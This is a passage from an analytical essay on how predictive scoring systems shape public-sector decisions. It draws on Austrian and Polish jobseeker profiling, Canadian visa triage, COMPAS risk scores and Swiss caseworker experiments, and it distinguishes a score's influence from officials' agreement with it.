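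Defenders of prediction reasonably argue that hand-written rules often serve vague goals, that agencies seldom test them, and that organised groups lobby for their own categories. An agency that uses a model must at least name the outcome it is after. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but reply that agencies could test hand-written rules too. They also concede that formal models can make discrimination easier to see. In Austria, for example, the published weight for women set off a public argument, which a caseworker's private prejudice could not have done. Prediction hides policy choices mainly when an agency treats a model's accuracy as justification for them or keeps the details to itself.

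Many public servants seem not to notice that they are making such choices. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, Nouws (2026) studied how Dutch public bodies develop algorithmic systems and concluded that public servants underestimate their influence as long as they don't consider themselves designers. Policy departments regarded themselves as clients and the technical staff as suppliers, even when both worked for the same organisation. Developers turned the policy departments' loosely worded requests into something they could build, which often meant defining the problem themselves. One interviewee described colleagues who thought of an algorithm as "just a system that does what it must do".

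Politicians gave little direction until a scandal or a new law forced them to. This left officials with questions they felt unable to settle. One legal adviser who had to complete an ethics assessment told Nouws, "I cannot answer it." Nouws relied on interviews and observation in a small number of organisations, so the study can't show how common the pattern is. It does show how a policy can come about without anyone believing that they made it, because the client assumes that the choices are technical and the developer assumes that the client has made them.

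### Those who introduce a system and those who oversee it

Even deliberate choices depend on other people to carry them out. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who introduces a system to achieve some goal for society, from the practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations one person at a time. A minister may want more women in work across the country, while a caseworker wants a sensible plan for her client. Both aims are reasonable, but they can conflict, and each person needs information that the other has. The minister needs to know how caseworkers will depart from the recommendations, and the caseworker needs to know what the recommendations are meant to achieve, which she can't learn from a list of the factors behind a score.

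Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated the conflict with a small simulation. They trained a model on a standard dataset of 506 records on house prices in Boston to predict whether prices were above or below the median. They penalised the model when its answers were linked to either of two sensitive features, the share of Black residents and the property tax rate. The size of each penalty represented how much the strategic decision-maker valued equality on that feature. They then asked which other penalties would have given almost the same decisions. If a reviewer could change just 1 per cent of the outcomes, a wide range of other penalties would have been consistent with the results, so it would be hard to tell from the decisions alone whose values had prevailed.

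The experiment also split the records into two areas, as if different caseworkers served each. When reviewers corrected some decisions to match the true answers, accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but the measured imbalance on the racial feature grew from 6.65 to 7.99. Each correction was right by itself, but together they undid part of what the system was for. The experiment only demonstrates a mechanism, since it involves no caseworkers and the labels divide the records about evenly, so a model with 45 per cent accuracy does worse than random guessing. But the mechanism matters in real offices, because a caseworker cannot tell from her own cases whether a national target is being met.

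The policy that citizens receive depends both on the choices of a system's designers and on officials who may not know the reasons for those choices.

### Weights that nobody picked

One objection to attributing these systems to human choices is that nobody chose the numbers inside a trained model. In Austria's published example, being female carried a weight of −0.14, which came from fitting a formula to old records.

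The service chose what each cut-off would mean, and as a result the model's weight for being a woman helped women at one cut-off and harmed them at the other. The model added up a person's weights and converted the total, z, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, a man with a total of 0.70 has a 66.8 per cent chance of short-term work and is placed in group A. An otherwise identical woman has a total of 0.56 and a 63.6 per cent chance, so she is placed in group B and gets more support. At the lower cut-off, a man with a total of −1.05 has a 25.9 per cent chance and stays in group B, while an otherwise identical woman has a total of −1.19 and a 23.3 per cent chance, so she drops into group C.

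Designers also decided to include sex and to add the weights together. Adding them assumes that an older woman with a health problem faces the sum of three separate disadvantages, but these may compound one another. The service had already chosen to keep the weight when the figure became public, and it defended the figure as a reflection of the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

The objection still has some force. Austria's system had 96 models, one for each combination of two outcomes, four groups of jobseekers and twelve points in a spell of unemployment. Probably no official considered every weight in all of them, and larger machine learning models have far more weights. The people who chose the procedure and accepted its results are answerable for using it, but they did not necessarily consider and approve the rule it produced.

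### Choices the agency never sees

A related objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that agencies often fail to recognise that they delegate policy to developers when they buy a decision system. One risk tool for American courts, the Public Safety Assessment, uses data on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong for such places, and courts there detain too many people. Local judges may not have chosen the data or even heard of them.

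An agency that can't examine a tool before buying it may not have chosen the policy inside the product, even though it chose the supplier. The usual reply is that the agency could have checked the tool against local figures. This is fair where the agency has the staff and the contractual rights to do so. But Nouws found that public bodies, especially smaller ones, thought they lacked the people to develop systems themselves, and such bodies may also struggle to examine the systems they buy.

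Building the system in-house doesn't solve the problem either. Poland's ministry used no outside contractor, but its formula was still kept secret from parliament. The Dutch developers whom Nouws studied often settled policy questions for colleagues in the same organisation. An agency can call a design choice its own only if someone with the authority to make it knew about it and approved it, regardless of who should take the blame when a design fails. Austria's service could claim the choices of time periods and of support for each group as its own, but Synthesis's first account of the cut-offs makes it less clear who decided where errors should fall.

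### A rule made before the person arrived

The most serious objection to the reply is that, although people made every choice, they weren't making choices about individual cases. When Austria's service fixed its cut-offs, it wasn't thinking about the bookkeeper or any other individual. The service acknowledged that its model also left out motivation, social skills and personal contacts. A general choice made years earlier may be good policy without being a judgement of her case.

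Legislation is general too, and people usually count that in its favour. A tax rate set years ago applies to people the legislators never met, and they don't complain that nobody judged them individually. Bovens and Zouridis point out that constitutional states spent much of the twentieth century limiting officials' discretion over individual cases. The Dutch student whose grant depended on whether an official had seen her in a car would have been better off with a general rule.

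Bovens and Zouridis also distinguish between two kinds of law, and whether this answer works depends on which kind is being applied. Some laws set conditions, such as granting a benefit to anyone whose income is below a certain amount. Software can apply these laws without taking away any judgement that the legislature wanted officials to make. Other laws state goals or list interests and require an official to weigh them in each case. A designer who turns such a law into points and cut-offs does the weighing in advance for everybody.

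Poland's statute was of the second kind, and an administrative court read its rules as calling for a flexible assessment of the individual. The judgement of the people who wrote the questionnaire doesn't meet that requirement, however careful they were. The individual assessment had to come from the clerk at the interview, who needed to give a reason for departing from the recommended profile and rarely departed from it.

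## What it means for a model to drive outcomes

Polish clerks may have kept to the recommended profiles because the tool controlled their decisions, or because they agreed with it and would have chosen the same profiles unaided. Finding out which depends on what it means for a model to "drive" an outcome, and critics use the word for at least four things:

- The score changes what officials decide in individual cases.
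- The score fixes the overall pattern of decisions, such as how many people an agency refuses and which groups they come from.
- The score settles which cases a person examines at all.
- The score changes the world, so that later data seem to confirm it.

An official's power to override the score protects people against only some of these. For example, it can't help when no official examines the case.

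### Influence and agreement

Agreement is the share of decisions that match what the model indicates, and an agency can calculate it from its records. Influence is the share of decisions that the score changed. The agency can't calculate this from its records because they contain only the decisions that officials made after seeing the scores.

The two measures are related. Suppose an official can only grant or refuse, and the model indicates one or the other in each case. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

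| Official's decision without the score | Official's decision with the score | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Matches the model | a |
| Differs from the model | Differs from the model | b |
| Differs from the model | Matches the model | c |
| Matches the model | Differs from the model | d |

Agreement is a + d without the score and a + c with it. The score changed the decision only in groups c and d, so influence is c + d. Subtracting the first agreement from the second gives

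(a + c) − (a + d) = c − d.

If no official moves against the score, d is zero, and therefore

influence = agreement with the score − agreement without it.

Seeing the score may push some officials to decide against it, perhaps because they distrust the tool and respond to a warning by looking for reasons to grant the claim. If this happens in a share d of cases, the score's influence is the difference plus 2d, so the difference alone gives only a minimum.

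### A thousand claims

Suppose an agency handles 1,000 benefit claims and its model flags 100 of them as suspicious. Officials would decide them as follows:

| | Flagged (100) | Not flagged (900) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused without scores | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Refused with scores | 70 | 10 | 80 |

An official agrees with the model by refusing a flagged claim or granting an unflagged one. Without scores, officials agree in 30 + 860 = 890 cases, or 89 per cent. With scores, they agree in 70 + 890 = 960 cases, or 96 per cent. If seeing a score never turns agreement into disagreement, influence is 7 per cent, because officials refuse 40 claims they would have granted and grant 30 they would have refused.

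The agency can truthfully say that 93 per cent of decisions would have been the same without the model, and that its officials rejected 30 of the 100 flags. A critic can also truthfully say that 40 of the 80 refusals happened only because of the flag. The agency's 93 per cent covers all 1,000 claims, most of which give nobody a reason to refuse them, and these easy cases dominate any figure for the whole group. An official who granted every claim without reading it would agree with the model 90 per cent of the time. The critic's figure covers only refusals, so it is more informative to someone whose claim was refused.

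Neither figure measures whether the model improved the decisions. If it detects false claims better than officials do, the 40 extra refusals may be correct, and some of the 30 people who gained may be people who shouldn't have.

The example also assumes that a score never pushes an official toward the opposite decision. The totals in the table would be the same if officials would have refused the 30 flagged claims they granted, and granted the 10 unflagged claims they refused, had they not seen scores. In that case the scores changed 150 decisions, influence is 15 per cent, and none of the 80 refusals would have happened without the scores. This is an unlikely extreme, but the totals alone can't rule it out. Field experiments that compare cases decided with and without scores have the same limit, so the change in agreement they measure is a minimum for influence.

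### No score or a different score

A score's influence is the difference between an official's decision and the one she would have made without any score. A person who thinks his score is wrong may want a different comparison. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen 2023) discusses Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge cited the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of extended supervision.

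Loomis asked for a new hearing, and the court refused. It held that it had used the scores only to corroborate its findings and would have passed the same sentence without them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that the court should instead have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the scores had been different.

A decision can depend on which score a tool gives even if the decision would have been the same without the tool. A judge who already thinks a defendant dangerous may pass the same sentence whether she sees a high score or none, while a low score would have led her to a lighter one. Measured against having no score, the score's influence in his case is zero, although his sentence did depend on it. The comparison with no score is useful to an agency deciding whether to adopt a tool. But a defendant who believes the tool confused him with someone else needs to know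 what sentence he would have received with the correct score.

### The pattern of decisions

A model can change an agency's decisions as a whole without any official noticing much. An official who handles 50 of the thousand claims would change three or four of them, and might remember the flags she rejected better than the ones she followed.

Suppose that migrants make up 50 of the 100 flagged claimants and 180 of the other 900, and that officials treat migrants and others alike within each group. Without scores, officials refuse 23 migrants, 15 from the flagged group and 8 from the other. With scores, they refuse 37 migrants, 35 from the flagged group and 2 from the other, while refusals of everyone else fall from 47 to 43. Influence is still 7 per cent and total refusals rise by only ten, but migrants' share of refusals rises from 33 to 46 per cent, even though officials treat migrants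 the same as anyone else with the same flag.

So overriding the model in one case doesn't resolve a complaint about the pattern. Officials rejected 30 of the 100 flags, but the shift still happened. To prevent it, they would have had to know which groups the model flags more often, and a caseworker can't learn that from her own files. Managers can see it if they count refusals by group, and can then change the threshold or the model.

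Liu and colleagues note that agencies often introduce risk tools along with other reforms. New Jersey detained far fewer defendants awaiting trial after it adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but such successes are hard to separate from a wider movement to reform prosecution. Albright could attribute a change in bail decisions to Kentucky's recommendation only because the risk levels stayed the same when the law changed. Simply comparing an agency's refusals before and after it installs a model may therefore give the model too much credit or blame.

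### Files that no official opens

Suppose the agency with 1,000 claims has its officials open only the 100 flagged files and lets software grant the other 900. The officials judge each file they open as they would have without a score, and they refuse 30 claims. Yet everyone they refuse was flagged, and 40 people whom they would have refused get their money because no official opened their files.

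Canada's immigration department uses software to decide how closely officers look at a file, although it automates approvals and not suspicion. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began in 2018 with online applications for visitor visas from China and India. IRCC (2022) then extended the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad. A visa depends on eligibility, which is whether the applicant meets the requirements of the programme, and on admissibility, which covers matters such as security, crime and health. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, described how the original system handled a file:

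1. Rules written by experienced visa officers pick out complex applications, such as those with signs of a criminal record, and send them to an officer for ordinary processing.
2. Rules that a machine learning program derived from past applications sort the remaining files into three tiers by complexity.
3. Software approves the eligibility of applicants in the simplest tier, such as a returning visitor with a good travel history.
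4. Officers decide eligibility for the two more complex tiers.
5. Officers check the admissibility of every applicant and make the final decision.

For most files in the simplest tier, then, no official examines eligibility. Nalbandian found that IRCC told officers not to revisit eligibility unless something relevant came up during their other checks. IRCC tested the software by sending officers 10 per cent of these files each day without telling them that the software had already approved the files. The officers' decisions matched the software's 99 per cent of the time.

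This figure is unusually useful because the officers in the test hadn't seen the result. It implies that automating this step changed about 1 per cent of eligibility decisions in the simplest tier, all in the applicant's favour. But it covers only approvals, so it can't show whether officers judge a file more harshly because it was placed in a more complex tier, which a refused applicant would want to know.

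### What officers know about the sorting

IRCC maintains that its officers stay in charge. According to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC also says in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that sorting helps it assign files to officers "without influencing their decisions". In May 2026 the immigration minister's press secretary told The Canadian Press (2026) that AI "plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications".

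That last statement is hard to defend. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists overseas visitor visas under "Automated decision making" because the software approves eligibility by itself. Machine learning produced some of the software's rules. A person still makes every refusal. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* classes triage as an administrative task outside the decision-making process, but it also reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across several programmes.

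Whether sorting influences refusals depends partly on what officers can see. The department's impact assessment for visitor visas states that officers don't know the sorting rules and receive no information about the software's analysis. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) explain, however, that officers handling work permit applications made from inside Canada get a spreadsheet with each application's triage result. IRCC trains these officers not to let the result influence them, and their manual describes the triage groups as giving "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level". Staff wrote all the rules for that system without machine learning.

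Even an officer who receives no triage result can infer that the software has probably not approved an applicant's eligibility if she has to decide it herself, though some of the files are tests. IRCC trains officers that a missing automatic approval doesn't mean they should refuse, which suggests that the department has considered this problem. Nobody outside the department can say how well the training works. A blind test like the one for the simplest tier, with officers judging complex files mixed at random among simple ones, would help to show this.

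### What applicants see

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's impact assessment and an official peer review of the visitor visa system with 3,227 posts from immigration forums on Reddit. The system's model is a decision tree, which sorts files by a series of simple tests. The department kept it over more complex models because it was easier to explain, but publishes neither the rules nor many of the records of its checks.

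Applicants therefore had to guess. One forum user wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours because his finances were insufficient, although he had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. People on the forums compared bank balances and waiting times to work out what the department wanted, and asked whether a passport or an American visa would affect the result. Das and colleagues call this an epistemic asymmetry, meaning that the department can explain the system to its auditors while applicants can't find out how it treated them.

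They found two other asymmetries. Applicants thought their nationality affected how the system treated them, whereas the department described one uniform procedure. And applicants experienced delay as a serious harm, which disrupted weddings and left pregnant women without their parents' help, while the department rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Only about 5 per cent of the posts concerned visitor visas specifically, and people who post about their cases are unlikely to be typical. The study is good evidence of what these applicants couldn't find out, but it can't show that the sorting caused any particular refusal.

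Das and colleagues also argue that faster processing mostly benefits people who already count as low-risk. The department's own figures partly support them. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system assesses the eligibility of simple files 87 per cent faster. IRCC replies that this gives officers more time for other files, which is plausible, but the 87 per cent figure doesn't measure how long those applicants wait.

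In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the lawyer Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each file, and argued that officers look for reasons to refuse applicants whom a system has marked as risky. If she is right, the sorting could also be changing individual decisions.

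Court figures can't confirm this. The Canadian Press reported that immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers blame automation, but the program they complain about most, Chinook, is a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' details and doesn't sort applications. The immigration department points to record numbers of applications and decisions, which would lead to more court cases even if officers decided as before.

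### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Canada's models learn partly from officers' earlier decisions. If officers once refused applicants from some country too readily, the software could treat similar applicants as less routine, officers would examine them more closely, and any extra refusals could enter the data for the next version. *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (Bellissimo, 2022) raised a related concern with Parliament, noting that IRCC also retrains the system with data about visitors who broke the terms of their stay. The department has lawyers and other specialists review the rules for discrimination. Nobody has shown that such a loop exists in Canada, and New Canadian Media reported that no independent review has looked for uneven outcomes from the triage system.

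In a loop of that kind, and in the policing loop that Busuioc describes, a prediction changes what officials record. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen consider a worse possibility, that a prediction changes what the person it is about does. They imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, arrested for possessing methamphetamine with intent to sell. A tool rates him as high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum of five years. In prison a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release he kills a man who owes the gang money. He reoffended, as the tool predicted, but on probation he would not have met the cellmate or the gang.

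A risk score can fulfil itself outside a thought experiment only if two things are true. Scores must affect sentences, and the judge's words in the Loomis case suggest that they sometimes do. Prison must also make some people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that found such an effect by comparing similar defendants who did and didn't go to prison. Possible reasons include lost jobs and housing, broken family ties and the company of other prisoners. If prison reliably reduced reoffending, a high score that led to prison would tend to make its own prediction false. The two argue that self-fulfilling scores are possible, but they don't identify a real case like Terrell's.

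The usual check on a tool, comparing its scores with outcomes, can't detect the problem. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 35 per cent chance of reoffending after probation and a 50 per cent chance after prison. A tool trained on similar people who went to prison gives each a score of 50 per cent. Judges consider this high and imprison them, and about 50 reoffend. The developer therefore finds the tool accurate. But only about 35 would have reoffended after probation, so prison accounts for the other 15.

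An irrelevant characteristic can also become a good predictor in this way. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen give the example of blue hair. Suppose judges imprison 80 per cent of blue-haired defendants and 20 per cent of everyone else, and put the rest on probation. Suppose also that any defendant has a 35 per cent chance of reoffending after probation and a 50 per cent chance after prison. Then 47 per cent of the blue-haired defendants reoffend, compared with 38 per cent of the others. A developer would find that hair colour predicts reoffending, and a tool that used it would send more blue-haired people to prison, which would keep their reoffending rate higher.

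Comparing people who received the same sentence exposes the error. Among those who went to prison, 50 per cent reoffend whatever their hair colour, but membership of a violent extremist group would probably still predict reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen admit that this test is crude. It can mislead if judges imprisoned people for reasons missing from the data, because the prisoners would then have differed from those on probation from the start. They know of no risk tool whose developers have tried to separate the two kinds of predictor. The developers of a reconviction scale that strongly influenced COMPAS said it ignored any effect of the sentence.

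One proposal is that a tool should give a separate prediction for each possible sentence. Instead of a single score, a judge would then see a 35 per cent risk of reoffending with probation and a 50 per cent risk with prison. She might still choose prison, which protects the public while it lasts, but she would know that it might make the defendant more dangerous afterwards.

The judge's freedom to depart from the score doesn't prevent this kind of harm. Terrell's judge could have ignored the tool. The judge deliberately chose the sentence to protect the public from a danger that the sentence then helped create. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen still don't reject risk tools, because a judge's private hunch that Terrell was dangerous could have led to the same events. Researchers can compare a tool's scores with what happened to people under different sentences, but a hunch leaves them little to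 examine.

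## How officials use scores when the final decision is theirs

According to step 3 of the socio-technical reply, an official can depart from the score. Many agencies give officials this power, and researchers have studied how they use it in employment offices, courts and child protection agencies. The extremes are the Polish clerks, who nearly always kept the profile they were shown, and Swiss caseworkers in an earlier trial, who appeared to ignore their tool when choosing programmes.

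### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

Polish clerks overrode the profiling tool in just under 1 per cent of cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a lower ministry figure of 0.58 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of the clerks had changed a profile at least once, which means many of them knew how.

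Clerks deferred to the profiling tool even though, in a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local offices called it useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

The clerks had little time to disagree with a profile. In 2014 there were on average 234 jobseekers for each clerk who counselled them. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen required questions. Clerks had to give a reason for changing a profile but not for accepting one. The ministry could inspect those reasons, and the software displayed a warning that the clerk "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

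But the override figure understates how much clerks decided, because they also supplied most of the answers the tool used to calculate the profile. They asked open questions, then picked the closest match from a list that the jobseeker couldn't see. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness. One clerk ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought the lack of an address was the main problem, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Clerks also had to decide whether someone who would commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage, counted as willing to commute.

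Some clerks made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic scoring suggested. A clerk who settles on a profile first and then picks answers that lead to it is recorded as accepting the tool's result, although she produced that result herself. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, call such workarounds "invisible discretionary practices" and found them among staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly.

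This is evidence of human agency, but it's a poor defence of the system. An open override at least leaves a reason on file, but here jobseekers couldn't check the answers that clerks had ticked or appeal against the profile. One jobseeker the researchers interviewed didn't know which profile the office had assigned or what the profiles meant.

Offices also differed, even with the same software and the same law. AlgorithmWatch found that in many places staff left the final decision to the computer, while elsewhere they treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the jobseeker. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of influence on clerks' oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Much of the earlier research had looked to the limits of human attention for an explanation.

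### Swiss caseworkers who ignored the advice

A decade before the Polish reform, Switzerland tested a more ambitious tool. It estimated how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have in the next year after each type of programme (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*). In the paper's example, a jobseeker could expect 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course. These estimates came much closer to a recommendation than a risk score does.

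The trial ran in 21 employment offices in the second half of 2005. The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and withheld them from 137 others. They still calculated predictions for the second group's clients but showed them to nobody, so they could count how often caseworkers chose the tool's top-ranked option without knowing what it was.

The figure was 12 per cent both for caseworkers who had access to the predictions and for those who did not. When the researchers counted any of the options that the tool rated as statistically best, it was 29 per cent in both groups. They excluded Geneva from these results because caseworkers there hardly opened the predictions.

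Caseworkers with and without access to the predictions agreed with the tool equally often, which gives only a minimum for the tool's influence. Its actual influence can't have been large, though, because caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers, and 21 of them never opened any. Nor did caseworkers already agree with the tool, since the choices of those without access looked very different from its suggestions.

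Behncke and colleagues suspected that caseworkers trusted their own experience more than the tool, or feared that a national version would one day bind them. Many also had different priorities from the law, which puts most weight on a rapid return to work and none on personal wellbeing. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, around 40 per cent of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal was to improve the client's personal situation, and only 25 per cent chose a rapid return to work. Behncke and colleagues concluded that a tool of this kind is unlikely to work if caseworkers keep full discretion and have no incentive to use it. They suggested paying caseworkers to follow the tool's advice during a pilot, so that researchers could find out whether the advice was good.

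Judges in Pennsylvania also overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), which draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials. Pruss attributes this more to the courts' routines and the way information reached judges than to distrust of algorithms. The state's sentencing commission had also altered the tool after years of opposition.

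In the Swiss trial, caseworkers went on choosing programmes as before, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that a model takes over decisions wherever an agency installs one. It also meant that the government's policy of providing better-matched programmes wasn't carried out.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Many critics fear what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's advice too much weight and follow it even against other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a tendency to dismiss such advice even when it is good. The Polish override rate looks like automation bias and the Swiss trial like algorithm aversion, but neither proves anything about how officials think. For example, a clerk who knows that a profile is wrong may still accept it because she has 233 other clients.

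Officials may also show selective adherence, which means accepting a recommendation when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. An official who does this might override the tool often and still make its errors more unequal, because she would mostly correct the errors that don't fit the stereotype. Suppose a tool wrongly flags ten migrants and ten other people for fraud, and the official clears two of the migrants and eight of the others. All ten overrides are correct, but eight migrants and only two other people remain wrongly flagged.

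In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands, comparing how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 participants, showed no sign of automation bias. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the adviser was a computer or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, showed neither tendency. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert.

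Participants in such an experiment have no clients waiting and no supervisor reading the log, so the results can't show how they would behave in an employment office. The results do make it less likely that officials follow computers simply because they are computers, which makes working conditions a more likely explanation in Poland.

### The Fribourg experiment

A score can also change an official's behaviour when it comes with no recommendation to accept or reject. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed a trial in which the Swiss canton of Fribourg predicted how many days each new jobseeker would be out of work. The canton wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. The tool made no recommendations that caseworkers could override.

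The trial covered 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and the 86 caseworkers who handled them. At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded facts and impressions, such as the person's motivation and the quality of their applications, and her own estimate of how long the person would be unemployed. The model then combined her entries with administrative records. She saw its prediction, on a coloured, barometer-like scale, in a random half of cases. Every caseworker therefore had clients of both kinds, and Arni and Körtner could compare how the same caseworker treated each.

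Behncke and colleagues had rejected this design for their own trial because they feared that caseworkers who saw predictions for some clients would apply what they learned to the rest. If that happened in Fribourg, the estimates probably understate the effect.

Arni and Körtner looked at caseworkers' decisions about sanctions, places on programmes, the number of job applications they required, and how soon they held a second meeting. Only the timing of second meetings clearly changed. When the model predicted at most 90 days of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the prediction were about 6 percentage points more likely to meet the client again within 30 days. For clients with longer predictions, seeing the prediction made no clear difference. Caseworkers put more effort into the clients with the best prospects, the opposite of what the canton intended.

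The extra attention seems to have helped people find work sooner. Among people with short predictions, those whose caseworkers saw the prediction were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have found a job within three months. These jobseekers may also have lowered the wage they would accept, although Arni and Körtner could measure this for only 1,174 people. Over the next two years they earned about as much as similar people in the control group and registered as unemployed again about as often. By twelve months, the gain in job-finding was no longer clearly larger for people with short predictions than for anyone else.

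The predictions were very poor. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3 per cent. In the control group, people predicted to be unemployed for 90 days or less were no more likely to find work within three months than people predicted to be unemployed for 91 to 180 days. Where caseworkers saw the predictions, those with the shorter prediction were about 7 percentage points more likely to find work in that time. Showing caseworkers the predictions therefore helped, to a small extent, to make them true, though in this case by helping people.

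### Pressure to beat the prediction

Cream-skimming, where staff favour easy clients because their quick success looks good in the statistics, doesn't seem to explain this. Swiss employment offices have a reason to do it. Half of an office's performance rating depends on how quickly its clients stop drawing benefits, and the rest on long-term unemployment, expired benefits and repeat registrations. But caseworkers can judge for themselves who is easy to place, so cream-skimming should appear even when they see no predictions. In the control group, caseworkers didn't give more early meetings to people they expected to find work quickly.

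Arni and Körtner propose that a prediction of how long a client will be unemployed shifts blame to the caseworker. If a client has been unemployed for five months and the file contains no prediction, a supervisor can't tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker was idle. If the file contains a prediction of two months, the caseworker looks responsible for the other three.

They express this as a choice of effort. Let b be the number of days the caseworker expects the client to be unemployed if she makes no extra effort. Her effort e runs from 0 to 1 and reduces this to b(1 − e). The prediction is p, and supervisors expect her to finish within κp days, where κ sets how strict they are. Her payoff is

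−αb(1 − e) − (β/2)e² − γ · 1[b(1 − e) > κp].

The first term is her loss when clients stay unemployed, and the second is her loss from the effort she makes. The last term is blame, which is γ if the expected duration exceeds the supervisors' limit and zero otherwise.

If blame played no part, she would choose e = αb/β and work harder for people she expects to be unemployed longer, as the canton hoped. To avoid blame, however, she needs an effort of at least 1 − κp/b, which rises as the prediction gets shorter. Suppose she expects 100 days and supervisors take the prediction literally (κ = 1). She then needs an effort of 0.1 if the prediction is 90 days and 0.4 if it is 60 days. If it is 150 days, she avoids blame without any extra effort.

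In practice a caseworker can't know exactly how long a client will take. In a second version of the model, effort only improves her odds of meeting the limit, and it improves them most when the limit is within reach. If she expects a client to take 70 days and the limit is 60, she has good reason to work harder. If she expects 300 days, she may not try, because even halving the time would leave her far over the limit.

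The data partly support this. When both the model and the caseworker predicted 90 days or less, seeing the model's prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 points. When the model predicted 90 days or less but the caseworker predicted three to six months, seeing the prediction made no difference. Caseworkers appear to have taken some of the time from ordinary cases, since early second meetings became 7 points less likely where both predictions were 91 to 180 days. One result doesn't fit well. When the caseworker predicted more than six months and the model at most 90 days, the chance rose by an estimated 6 points or so, although the model of blame implies that caseworkers have little reason to try in these cases. That estimate is imprecise.

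The explanation also assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions when they judged caseworkers, which Arni and Körtner didn't test. They also didn't know how useful caseworkers thought a meeting would be, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on meetings. Some caseworkers may have believed that another meeting would most help a client who was nearly employable, and a short prediction may have strengthened that belief.

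If these accounts of blame are right, predictions and recommendations affect officials in opposite ways. In Kentucky, the law's recommendation protected judges from blame when a lenient decision went wrong. In Fribourg, the prediction took away an excuse caseworkers would otherwise have had. An agency that shows its staff only a prediction, in order to leave them free to decide, might therefore put more pressure on them than before.

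### How good the overrides are

Officials who override a tool may or may not improve on it. Bail is a good test because American judges have a fairly narrow task when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law directs judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest. Judges there saw a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain, and they often overrode the recommendation for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

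A judge can reduce misconduct by detaining more people, even if she chooses badly whom to detain. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 800 with the lowest scores instead.

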